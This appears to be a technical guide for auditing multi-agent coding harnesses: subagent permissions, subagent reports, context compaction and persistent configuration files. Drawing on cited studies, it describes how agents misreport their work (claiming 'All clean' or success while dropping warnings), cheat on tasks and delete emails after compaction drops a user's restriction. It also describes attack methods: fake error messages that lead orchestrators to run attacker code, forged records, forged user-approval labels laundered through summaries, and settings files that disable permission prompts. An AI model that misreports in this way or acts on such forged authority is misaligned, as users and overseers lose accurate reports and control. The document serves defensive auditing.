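If a brief says that the user has approved an action or accepts a risk, the auditor should be able to find the user message that says so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises against treating an earlier agent's output as proof of authorisation. It recommends checking each privileged action against current authority when the agent attempts it.

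The brief may also contain data that the subagent has no permission to fetch, because the parent can look up the data and paste it into the subagent's prompt. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes limits that data owners can set on delegated access, but acknowledges that they do not prevent this. A correct list of permissions therefore does not show that a subagent cannot see confidential material.

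### Inspecting a new subagent's permissions

A subagent's permissions need to be compared with its parent's permissions and with its own task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a precise rule for the first comparison. A parent may grant a subagent authority only if the purpose is no broader than the parent's and the data labels, operations and destinations are all subsets of the parent's. The subagent must also have fewer levels of further delegation left than its parent. For example, an orchestrator that may send a contract summary to the user and to an internal destination can permit a formatting subagent to send it only to the user, but the orchestrator cannot add an outside web address.

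This comparison is not enough by itself, because a subagent with all of its parent's tools and one less level of delegation would pass even if its job required none of those tools. The role-based limit proposed by Cai and colleagues would catch that case, provided someone has written down what each role needs.

The auditor must check the permissions a subagent actually has, because in Claude Code the subagent's definition may not show them. By default, Claude Code's subagents inherit the main conversation's tools, except those removed by two filters, and the built-in subagents also inherit the conversation's permission rules. A fork, a subagent that continues from the parent's conversation, skips both filters and gets exactly the parent's tools. Anthropic says that Claude Code ignores unrecognised fields in a subagent's definition without reporting an error. If a developer misspells the field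 that forbids certain tools, the file will appear to restrict the subagent, but the harness will not enforce the restriction.

The auditor should read the tool list in the captured request and try a forbidden action in a disposable environment. The auditor should also test access to credentials, network destinations and folders, because a single terminal tool may give access to all three.

It also matters whether the subagent can question its brief. Claude Code doesn't let ordinary subagents use the tool for asking the user a question. A subagent that doubts an instruction can stop and say so in its report, but the orchestrator that wrote the brief will read that report first. For actions that could do serious damage, the harness needs a way to send the question directly to the user.

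Two further checks require a running subagent. The auditor can withdraw an instruction from the parent after the subagent has started and see whether the subagent still follows it. The auditor can also stop the parent halfway through a task and see whether every agent below it stops too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents may keep running unseen after their parent has ended, so the stop signal has to reach all of them.

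## Checking what a subagent reports back

The subagent's report is the orchestrator's only source of information about what the subagent read and did. Anthropic says that in Claude Code only the subagent's final message goes back to the parent, and OpenAI recommends that Codex subagents return summaries instead of raw output. If a document has an impossible date or no named author, the orchestrator won't have that information unless the subagent includes it in the report.

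Under the instruction levels that He and colleagues define, a report that returns as tool output ranks no higher than the file the subagent read, so it doesn't gain authority the way a brief does. But it can gain credibility, which an auditor who compares only instruction levels will miss. When a subagent reports a claim from an unknown web page as its own finding, the orchestrator may accept the claim even though it would have doubted the page.

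### Error reports that redirect the orchestrator

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) reports attacks on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The models used (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) are now several generations old.

In the basic attack, a user asks the system to open a file or web page, and the orchestrator passes the job to a subagent. The file or page contains hostile text written to look like an error message. The subagent reports this text as the result of its attempt, and the orchestrator tries to work around the error as it would a real one, in this case by having an agent that can run code execute the attacker's code. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, because the subagent turns an outsider's request into an apparently genuine status report.

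In the main test, which started from a web page, the attack's average success rate across models was 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. Rates for individual combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% to 100%. The printed averages for AutoGen, 58% to 64%, are probably too low. Averaging the paper's per-model figures gives 67% to 77%, and the paper seems to have swapped the AutoGen averages for this test with those for a similar attack through a local file.

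Three older prompt injection methods had success rates of 0% or 1% on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page attacks. As with Llama 4 in the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, higher authority can't explain the difference. More likely, the model recognised the direct request as dangerous but mistook the relayed one for a routine obstacle.

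In several Crew AI runs, the coding subagent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the subagent to run the code. These success rates are weak evidence about current coding agents, but one agent's warning can still fail to reach the agent that decides what to do.

In July 2025 the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit and published several variants in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. In one, a tool with a reassuring name adds hostile text to its results. In another, a web page gets an agent to save a false user preference, which takes effect when the user later opens a different page. A third uses a loop in which one agent creates a page that a second agent reads and acts on. A safety check that screened only one source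 of text missed hostile text from another. The demonstrations show that these attacks are possible, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

Trail of Bits concludes that a manipulated agent can give false information about its own security checks. A subagent's statement that it found a page safe is therefore no more reliable than its other claims. The company recommends putting checks in the software that coordinates the agents and having that software record the source of text passed between them.

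### A forged record and a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby's *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) has the most detailed evidence on current products. They tested whether an orchestrator that would spot a forgery itself still accepts it from a subagent.

The researchers wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who designed a certain treaty, each with a question that had two possible answers. The agent had to find the answer in a folder of documents that always included the genuine record. The researchers then added one or more forged documents supporting the wrong answer. Each forgery had the same two flaws. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. An error counted only if the same agent had answered correctly without the forgery.

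In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 was the subagent. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol was the orchestrator and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra was the subagent. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180. A dash means Wang and Mannby did not run that combination.

| Harness and type of forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads alone | Weaker subagent reports | Equally strong subagent reports |
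|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, expert's annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repeated false sources | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Opus 5 made one mistake when it read the five combined forgeries itself and 75 when it relied on Haiku's reports. With the forged annotation, GPT-5.6 Sol went from no mistakes to 44 when it delegated the reading. Delegating to an equally strong model produced almost no errors, and delegating to the weaker model produced none when the files were clean. In these cases, the errors depended on a weaker model reading forged documents, not on delegation alone.

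Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Their results with the annotation fit this fairly well, since the weaker models made 22 and 58 mistakes alone and the full systems made 20 and 44. But with the five combined forgeries, Haiku alone was wrong 136 times and the system only 75 times, so Opus must have caught some of the errors or triggered better searches. Even with the annotation, only five of the 22 facts that Haiku got wrong alone were among the system's 20 errors. Run-to-run variation probably explains part of this difference, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13.0% of the time.

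In Claude Code, the researchers could read the reports that Opus received. With the combined forgeries, when Opus opened the file itself, it pointed out in all 180 runs that the forged record's origin was missing. Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus gave the wrong answer after 21 of the 96 reports that mentioned it (22%) and 54 of the 84 that did not (64%).

This suggests that the missing warning caused many of the errors, though Haiku chose what to leave out and may have left out more in the harder cases. The result for the single forged annotation was less clear. Only 55 reports kept the warning, and the error rate was 7% with it and 13% without it, a difference that could be chance. Opus also had the warning in the 21 cases above and still accepted the forgery, so a more complete report would not have prevented every error.

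The form of delivery also mattered. An orchestrator adopted the claim in a forged report in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when the report arrived as a subagent's tool result, but in 18 of 39 cases (46%) when the same text arrived as a message from a fellow agent. Instruction levels determine which orders take priority but don't measure whether a factual claim is reliable, so a model that has learned to treat tool output as information may well believe a false report because it arrives as tool output.

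### How far the result reaches

Wang and Mannby made the orchestrators delegate. In Claude Code, they removed Opus's file tools, so it could not check the documents even if a subagent's report seemed doubtful. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate and then check that it had. The results therefore show what happens when a weaker model is the only reader, but not how often an orchestrator would delegate this way on its own.

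Wang and Mannby also say that each product uses a cheaper subagent by default, but this no longer matches the documentation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom subagent uses the main conversation's model unless someone sets another. The built-in Explore subagent always ran on Haiku before version 2.1.198, but it now inherits the main model too, capped at Opus. Codex subagents also inherit the parent's model. A user who chooses a strong model and keeps the default settings is therefore closer to the condition with equally strong agents, where errors were rare.

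It is still easy to end up with subagents that run on cheaper models. Anthropic recommends Haiku subagents as a way to control costs, and OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra for exploring code and reviewing large files. An auditor should check which model each subagent really uses, including any model set in project files, and what triggers delegation. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* said that Codex should start subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. According to the newer documentation, an AGENTS.md file or a skill can also call for delegation, so someone who can edit those files can influence whether the orchestrator reads a source itself.

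The near-perfect scores for direct reading hold only for some forgeries. Wang and Mannby count two errors in 1,080 direct trials, but this excludes the forgeries that fooled the orchestrators. With the correction notice, Codex was wrong in 172 of 180 trials without a subagent. With the notice's two flaws removed, Opus was wrong 175 times without a subagent and 173 times with one, while Codex was wrong all 180 times in both setups. A strong reader can help when a forgery contains a detectable flaw, but it may still miss the flaw.

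The attack also failed to transfer to a code repository. Wang and Mannby suggest this was because a quick text search was enough to check the claim. They found that orchestrators took about half as many tool-using turns when they delegated (3.2 instead of 6.3 in Claude Code with the combined forgeries), so delegation may take away the opportunity to check. Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis because delegation also changed what the orchestrator was looking at.

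In software work, whether an orchestrator can check a claim in a subagent's report probably depends on the kind of claim. The orchestrator can search the code to see whether a function exists, but the code won't show whether a maintainer approved a change or a team withdrew a warning. In a small extra test with an issue tracker, the orchestrator made no errors in 19 direct runs and eight errors in 20 delegated runs, so coding agents can also make these errors when the evidence is in discussions and records.

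### From a false belief to an unauthorised action

Every error in these experiments was a wrong answer to a question about a fictional fact. No agent deleted anyone's files or exceeded its permissions. Explicit instructions hidden in the documents failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. The forgeries that worked looked like ordinary records and contained no instructions.

A false belief leads to an unauthorised action when the user has made the action depend on a fact. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to replace a library, but only with a successor that its maintainers have officially announced. A subagent reads a forged announcement in an issue tracker and reports the name of the successor. If the orchestrator has permission to install packages and nothing checks the announcement again, it installs the attacker's package, believing that it is doing what the user asked.

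*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related step without an attacker. In its synthetic office tasks, a reviewing model correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing approval, and another model then wrote a handoff for the agent that would act. Some handoffs mentioned the approval but left it for the next agent to sort out. With those handoffs, the reason to stop was no longer treated as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the acting agent requested a forbidden action in 60.8%. Handoffs that passed the finding on unchanged led to no forbidden actions.

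Sun and colleagues then repaired damaged handoffs. Restoring the full finding (that work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile) cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0.0%. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop instruction also cut them to zero, but adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. A subagent that reports "approval is missing" may therefore be accurate and still fail to prevent the action. It also has to report that the action can't go ahead without the approval.

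These rates may be higher than a real system's, because the acting agent was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. The agent also chose its actions from a list of labels. Still, the experiment shows that a weakened report can change what the next agent tries to do, even when that agent's permissions stay the same.

The damage can also stay hidden. When Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. Another agent that received the same handoff without that instruction could make the original mistake. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss of doubt, in which an agent has to commit to something definite before the next agent can use it, and the next agent then treats an uncertain choice as settled.

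A test could connect the forged-record results to security by making a harmless action depend on the forged fact. The user might allow the orchestrator to create a marker file only if a certain record shows approval, when the genuine record shows a refusal and the forged one shows approval. The auditor would compare how often the orchestrator creates the file after reading the records itself, after a report from a weaker subagent, and after a report from an equally strong one. Triedman and colleagues tested a full path from hostile content to action, but with much older models and a different kind of deception.

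### When the label decides whom to believe

An orchestrator with several subagents may receive conflicting reports. Some harnesses show it which model each subagent uses, and this label can affect which report it follows.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight orchestrator models on 1,890 tasks built around this problem, using three harnesses, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. In each task, one of four subagents received a hidden risky goal, such as ignoring a danger or following an attack in the material, while the other three worked for the user. The researchers also varied the displayed model name, its tier (frontier or efficient) and whether the model appeared to belong to the orchestrator's family.

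Orchestrators asked for and obtained a response from the risky subagent in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The labels had a smaller effect on the orchestrators' final actions, which followed the risky response in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. After contradicting evidence arrived, changing the displayed model name raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%.

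Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels. However, in their published paired examples, the set of models changes along with the labels, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the same subagents and reports and changing only the displayed names.

When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still adopted the risky advice or let the risky subagent do the work in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 combinations of model and harness. Such contradictions occurred in a minority of runs. There were none in most tasks where orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, and the risky subagent kept control despite a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 runs.

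Consulting all four subagents cut adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% among tasks with at least one unsafe response. But when a response recommended something dangerous, a safer one was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Timing mattered more than the number of reports. When all four reports and a contradiction were available, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

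Sometimes the safer report never reached the orchestrator. Even when the harness had started every requested subagent, the orchestrator could see that report in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks, 51.3% of Pi tasks, and only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks. An auditor therefore has to compare what each subagent wrote with what the orchestrator received, because adding a second reviewer does not help if the harness loses its report.

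Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with one orchestrator model, Minimax M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, but the end-of-task harm score got slightly worse in two. Proving the labels were genuine made that score worse in all three, possibly because it gave the orchestrator more reason to trust the name. A check before any change to the workspace improved most scores in OpenCode and Pi but made six of eight worse in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often lacked the safer report. The check also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

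A genuine label shows which model produced a report, which can help an investigation, but not whether the subagent read hostile material or understood what it read.

### Testing the remedies

Wang and Mannby compared three ways to stop a forged record from misleading the orchestrator in a real harness. Each test had 40 runs.

| Remedy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15/40 |
| A verifier requires the subagent to quote the original record | 3/40 |
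| A sceptical verifier knows only that the files may be unreliable | 1/40 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0/40 |

All three worked much better than doing nothing, but 40 runs are too few to rank them. The sceptical instruction takes the least extra work, and it may be enough for forgeries with visible flaws. It could also make an agent reject true reports, so any test of it needs clean files as well as forged ones.

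Quoting gives the orchestrator something to inspect, but the subagent still chooses the quotation. It may quote the forgery accurately and leave out the genuine record, or it may alter the wording. A harness can prevent altered wording by asking the subagent for only a file and line range, and fetching the text directly. To catch selective quotation, the orchestrator needs enough of the surrounding source to see the date, the author and any conflicting record.

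In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby gave five strong models a report from a worker that an attacker had tried to mislead. The models answered wrongly 94.7% to 98.0% of the time without the source, but made no errors in 780 trials with it, even though the workers were just as misled. The high error rates are less alarming than they look, because a model with only a false report has little basis for a correct answer. The trials with the source show that strong models can reject a bad report if they have the evidence.

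Delegation is partly meant to keep hostile text away from an agent with broad permissions, so having that agent read the source to check a report reintroduces the risk. Wang and Mannby's orchestrators resisted explicit instructions in the files, but attackers may find more effective ones. For important claims, it is safer to give both the source and the report to a strong model in a separate context, with no tools that can change anything. The model adds little protection if it is given only the first subagent's summary. Its answer should be as narrow as the decision allows, for the same reason that return values are typed.

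Long chains of agents need the same access to the source. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the knowledge lost in a series of handoffs to summarising earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. If a subagent passes on a report from its own subagent, the orchestrator should be able to read the original source without relying on either summary.

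### Comparing a report with the record

An auditor should start by comparing the subagent's full session with the report exactly as the orchestrator received it. The auditor should look for reasons for doubt that the report leaves out, such as a failed command, a conflicting document, an unknown author or a decision that the subagent called provisional. A canary can show only whether text passed through. To test whether warnings go missing, the auditor can plant a harmless document with an obvious flaw, confirm that the subagent notices the flaw and check whether the report still mentions it.

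Reports of finished work need the same treatment, even when no attacker is involved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only one line of its output, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but that line did not show that the files had no errors. In another case, an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client and told the user that the plugin would start normally, but it still hung on the user's next attempt. Both agents ran a check but claimed more than its result showed. Putting the command and its unfiltered output next to the claim would have made this easy to see.

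The claim should also match the current state of the files. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) studied agents that announced their own fixes and found two cases where the file named in the announcement did not contain the fix. The code alone could not show whether the agent had edited the wrong file or named the wrong one. Other agents may rely on such an announcement and drop their own precautions. If a subagent reports that it has removed hostile text or fixed a permission rule, the harness should check the file or the rule before the orchestrator relies on the report.

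## Checking summaries that replace the conversation

Compaction shortens an agent's own conversation, much as a report shortens a subagent's work for another agent. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The summary can make a line from a file look like the user's own words, and it can also leave out something the user said.

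### How compaction works

A model's context window is the most text it can read at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually start compaction when the conversation fills 90% to 95% of the window. Some also let the user start it with a command.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Codex harness sends the entire conversation to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, which then replaces the conversation in later requests. Gemini CLI works in much the same way. Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, and OpenCode can also delete the results of old tool calls.

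Agents often keep the full conversation on disk, but they no longer work from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token conversation with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take 26 minutes, so doing this for every request isn't practical. Harnesses instead keep the existing summary, and the next compaction summarises it along with whatever came after it. If the first summary gives a line the wrong source, the tool output needed to correct the mistake is no longer in the agent's context.

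*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary into the conversation as a user message. The paper also found this placement in the code of eight other tools, including Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI and Cline. The Codex finding applies to compaction on the user's machine, not to the OpenAI service that returns an encrypted summary.

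A sentence from a file therefore returns at the user level, as in the changelog example. Fei and colleagues tested this effect with Progent, a program in which a model works out from the user's latest message what the agent may do. The permitted actions expanded in 21 of 30 cases when a summary replaced that message, but in none of 28 when the same summary arrived as a tool result. The second result follows largely from Progent's design, because at this point it reads only the user's message. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a program trusts the user label, but it doesn't measure how much the label influences a coding model.

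### Why a text label cannot prove who spoke

Some harnesses send the conversation to the summarising model as typed messages, so a file's contents arrive in a field marked as tool output. Others flatten it into one string, with a text label before each part naming its source as the user, the agent or a tool.

When a flattening harness summarises the session in which the agent read the hostile changelog, it writes its label for tool output and pastes the changelog after it. If the changelog contains text identical to the harness's user label, the resulting string has a user label forged by an outsider alongside the harness's own. The string doesn't show which is which, because the harness has discarded the field that recorded the difference.

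In a typed message, an imitation label stays inside the tool field, and the model's interface later adds the real role markers, which are normally reserved symbols that ordinary text can't produce. A flattening harness can get similar protection by escaping (altering) any text in the tool output that looks like one of the harness's labels. None of the five flattening harnesses that Dabirsiaghi examined did this.

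Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any program that has to judge authorship from text alone. Let P_L be the distribution of everything the program reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. If p_L and p_A are the probabilities that the program accepts the record in each case, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If the attacker's record looks exactly like a genuine one and nothing else in the input depends on who wrote it, the distance is zero, and the program accepts forgeries as often as genuine records. A better prompt or a stronger model can't change this. In practice, the surrounding text often contains clues to who wrote the record, so a model may do better than the worst case, but its answer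 is still a guess.

### A forged approval in nine harnesses

Dabirsiaghi measured the effect of flattening. Each test conversation included tool output with a forged line that looked like the user's standing approval for a command. The line went through each harness's real code for preparing the conversation and its real compaction prompt, five times on each of three frontier models. A model then judged whether the summary attributed the approval to the user, which Dabirsiaghi calls laundering.

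| What the summariser receives | Harness | Approval recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, OpenCode, Aider | 15/15 each |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14/15 |
| One string with text labels | Cline | 13/15 |
| Messages typed by role | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0/15 each |

Fifteen runs are too few to rule out a low rate in any one of the typed harnesses, but the gap between the groups is far too large to be chance. The typed harnesses often kept the approval in the summary but described it as part of a document's contents. The comparison did not include Claude Code.

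The forged label accounted for most of the attack's success. In a separate test with pi, an open-source coding agent, the approval was mistaken for the user's in 87% of cases with the label and 6% without it. Dabirsiaghi therefore expects escaping to stop most of these attacks, though the study doesn't test escaping directly.

To test whether an agent would act on the false approval, Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple agent with a terminal and no approval step. The agent ran the outsider's command in five of five runs when the original conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five when it was about 263,000. A genuine approval produced the same counts, and without any approval the agent never ran the command. Longer conversations therefore seem to have made the agent more cautious about the command without making it better at spotting the forgery. With summaries from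 the other four flattening harnesses, the agent ran the command in four of five runs for OpenHands and one of five for each of the other three.

The most realistic test used the actual pi program and a scripted user. The agent read an outsider's setup page, inspected the program recommended there and declined to run it. In three of six sessions with the forged line, the agent ran the program after compaction and a neutral message from the user. In six matching sessions without the forged line, it never ran the program after compaction, but one of these sessions can't be used for comparison because the agent had run the program earlier.

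In one successful attack, the summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that the user had since approved the program. Preserving the agent's reasons still seems to help. When Dabirsiaghi put a detailed refusal into the test conversations, the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs.

These execution results come only from OpenAI models, partly because Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the hostile conversation in 10 of 18 attempts. The simple agent also had no sandbox, whereas the Codex sandbox would by default have blocked the network access the command needed.

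A forged restriction can also do damage. When one put a folder off limits, the agent's plan avoided the folder in 92% of cases, compared with 98% after a real instruction and 6% with no instruction. A review agent could therefore skip a file that contains a backdoor. Every planted claim that reached the first summary was still there after five rounds of compaction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists compaction without source filtering among the ways hostile text gets into an agent's memory.

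### Comparing the summary with the user's messages

An instruction to the summariser can reduce laundering but can't restore the missing roles. Gemini CLI's compaction prompt tells the summariser not to follow instructions found in the conversation. When Dabirsiaghi tried the prompt on flattened conversations, this rule cut laundering from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% with Zhipu's. A summariser that follows the rule can still record the forged line as the user's wish, because its task includes recording what the user wants.

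The harness still has the real user messages, however, and Dabirsiaghi's provenance check uses them. Once the summary is ready, ordinary code compares each claim attributed to the user with what the user wrote and with the untrusted text. If a claim matches the untrusted text more closely by a set margin, the code relabels it as unattributed but leaves it in the summary.

At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of laundered claims and demoted 2% of legitimate content. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all laundered claims but also demoted at least 72% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

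The check therefore misses 23% of laundered claims, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. The 2% figure is uncertain because the legitimate content came from only four sessions. The check is designed to catch only false claims about what the user said.

In a multi-agent system, a subagent receives its brief as a user message. If the brief contains a line copied from the changelog, the check will treat that line as genuine. To avoid this, the check would have to compare the subagent's summary with the original user's messages rather than with the brief.

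Typed roles also leave a gap. Fei and colleagues found that frontier models often flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data that looked like an ordinary record. If a program treats a summary containing such data as the user's request, it may permit an action the user never wanted.

The proposed solution gives the agent and the program that sets its permissions different texts. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and keeps the messages word for word through compaction. The agent reads the summary, while the permission program reads only the tagged messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked test runs, no attacker's action succeeded. The method can't verify that a document is genuine if the user has told the agent to take a value from it, and an attacker who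 damages the record can still stop the agent from working.

### Restrictions that disappear without an attacker

Compaction can also drop a restriction that the user stated. No text gains authority and the agent's permissions stay the same, but the agent may treat a forbidden action as allowed. In the library example, the user might have told the orchestrator to leave the settings files alone, and the summary might omit that instruction.

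Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the restriction in 28 of those 30. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the message repeated the restriction, so keeping a restriction in context doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

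In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's restrictions and preferences. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real GitHub issues. Salle and colleagues report that summaries in 44 real Claude Code sessions kept 81% of 269 constraints. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open models and made many of their conversations by joining separate ones, so the 81% is probably closer to what users of commercial coding agents experience.

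Despite that average, the summaries in the real sessions lost 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change, compared with 6.2% of the requirements for what to build. An agent can often work out what it was building from the files, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar imbalance, with an effect 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for firm safety norms.

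The losses add up over a long session. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why they began. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier barely changed task scores, so good scores can hide the loss of rules.

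Keeping constraints outside the summary helps. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a separate list of constraints, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen found that pinning the constraints reduced violations to zero, using about 47 tokens. A third option is to keep the user's messages themselves. Codex does this when it compacts locally, and *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental method that does the same.

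The harness has to track which messages the user typed. After the first compaction, the summary is also labeled as a user message, so a list of all messages with that label could include a forged approval from the summary. A restriction that the harness enforces through permissions doesn't depend on the summary.

### Checks before and after a forced compaction

An auditor can test for both failures in one disposable session. Before compaction:

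1. Read the code that prepares the conversation for the summariser. Find out whether it sends typed messages or a single string and, if it sends a string, whether it escapes its own labels.
2. State several restrictions as the user: one on which files the agent may change, one on how it should work and one that requires approval. Plant a canary in a file the agent will read. For a flattening harness, add a second canary that imitates a user message.
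3. Confirm that the agent obeys the restrictions and ignores the canaries while it still has the full conversation. Otherwise, a later failure says little about the summary.
4. Continue to a realistic length. On one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, summaries kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens but far fewer in longer conversations.
5. Save the full conversation and a separate copy of everything the user typed, then force the compaction. In another session, let it start automatically, since the harness may handle the two cases differently.

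After compaction:

1. Capture the next request. Record the summary's message type and which of the user's original messages remain.
2. Look for every approval and restriction that the summary attributes to the user in the saved messages. Then look for each real restriction in the summary, and note any that are missing, weaker or reversed. Do the same for the agent's own warnings and refusals.
3. Ask the agent to continue without authorising anything new, and watch whether it breaks a restriction or acts on a canary. Try several wordings, because the user's next message made a large difference in Dabirsiaghi's live tests.
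4. Run the same session without the canaries, and again without compaction, to see which of them caused the change.
5. Compact several more times and repeat the checks, because restrictions can disappear in later rounds.
6. Repeat the test in a subagent, and compare its summary with the original user's messages as well as the brief.

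## Checking files and settings that later sessions obey

Standing configuration, meaning the files and settings that a harness loads as instructions in later sessions, can keep a stranger's text in effect much longer than a compaction summary, which lasts only as long as its session. In the library example, the orchestrator saved notes from the changelog in AGENTS.md, and they became project rules.

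An agent can write such a file itself or run a program that writes it. Either way, the user may never see a permission request, because editing project files is a coding agent's normal work and many harnesses allow it without approval.

### What the harness loads, and when

The exact timing varies by harness and version, but the main kinds of standing configuration usually work as follows.

| Surface | What a change affects | When it takes effect |
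|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | The rules an agent follows in the project | At the next launch, or in some harnesses when the agent reads something in the same folder |
| Custom subagent definitions | A subagent's system prompt and tools | When an agent starts that subagent after the harness has loaded the definition |
| Skills | A short description in every session, and full instructions on use | The description at the next launch, the rest when an agent invokes the skill |
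| Stored goals | The task an agent keeps working on | Each time the agent stops with the goal unfinished |
| Scheduled tasks | A request that starts new work | At the set time |
| Hooks, commands the harness runs at set moments | What runs before or after an agent's actions | At the next such moment after the harness loads the hook |
| Tool-server settings | Which outside tools the harness starts and connects | At the next launch |
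| Approval settings | Which actions run without asking the user | At the next launch |

Instruction files, subagent definitions, skills, goals and scheduled tasks give text to a model, which may still refuse to act on it. Hooks, tool-server settings and approval settings change what the harness does, so the model may have no chance to refuse. They also fall outside He et al.'s definition of escalation, because no text has to reach a model at a higher level. An auditor who looks only at captured model requests can miss them.

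In one such case, reported by the news digest clawdbytes (2026), a repository could include a settings file that switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. Claude Code applied this file before the step that asks whether the user trusts the folder, so the trust question never appeared. Anthropic fixed the order in version 2.1.53.

A consent prompt may cover more than the user expects. Antunovic reports in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI carry a user's approval of a project folder over to every later session. The three vendors treated this as intended behaviour and closed the report without a fix. If a hostile settings file arrives in an update a month after the approval, the user may not be asked again.

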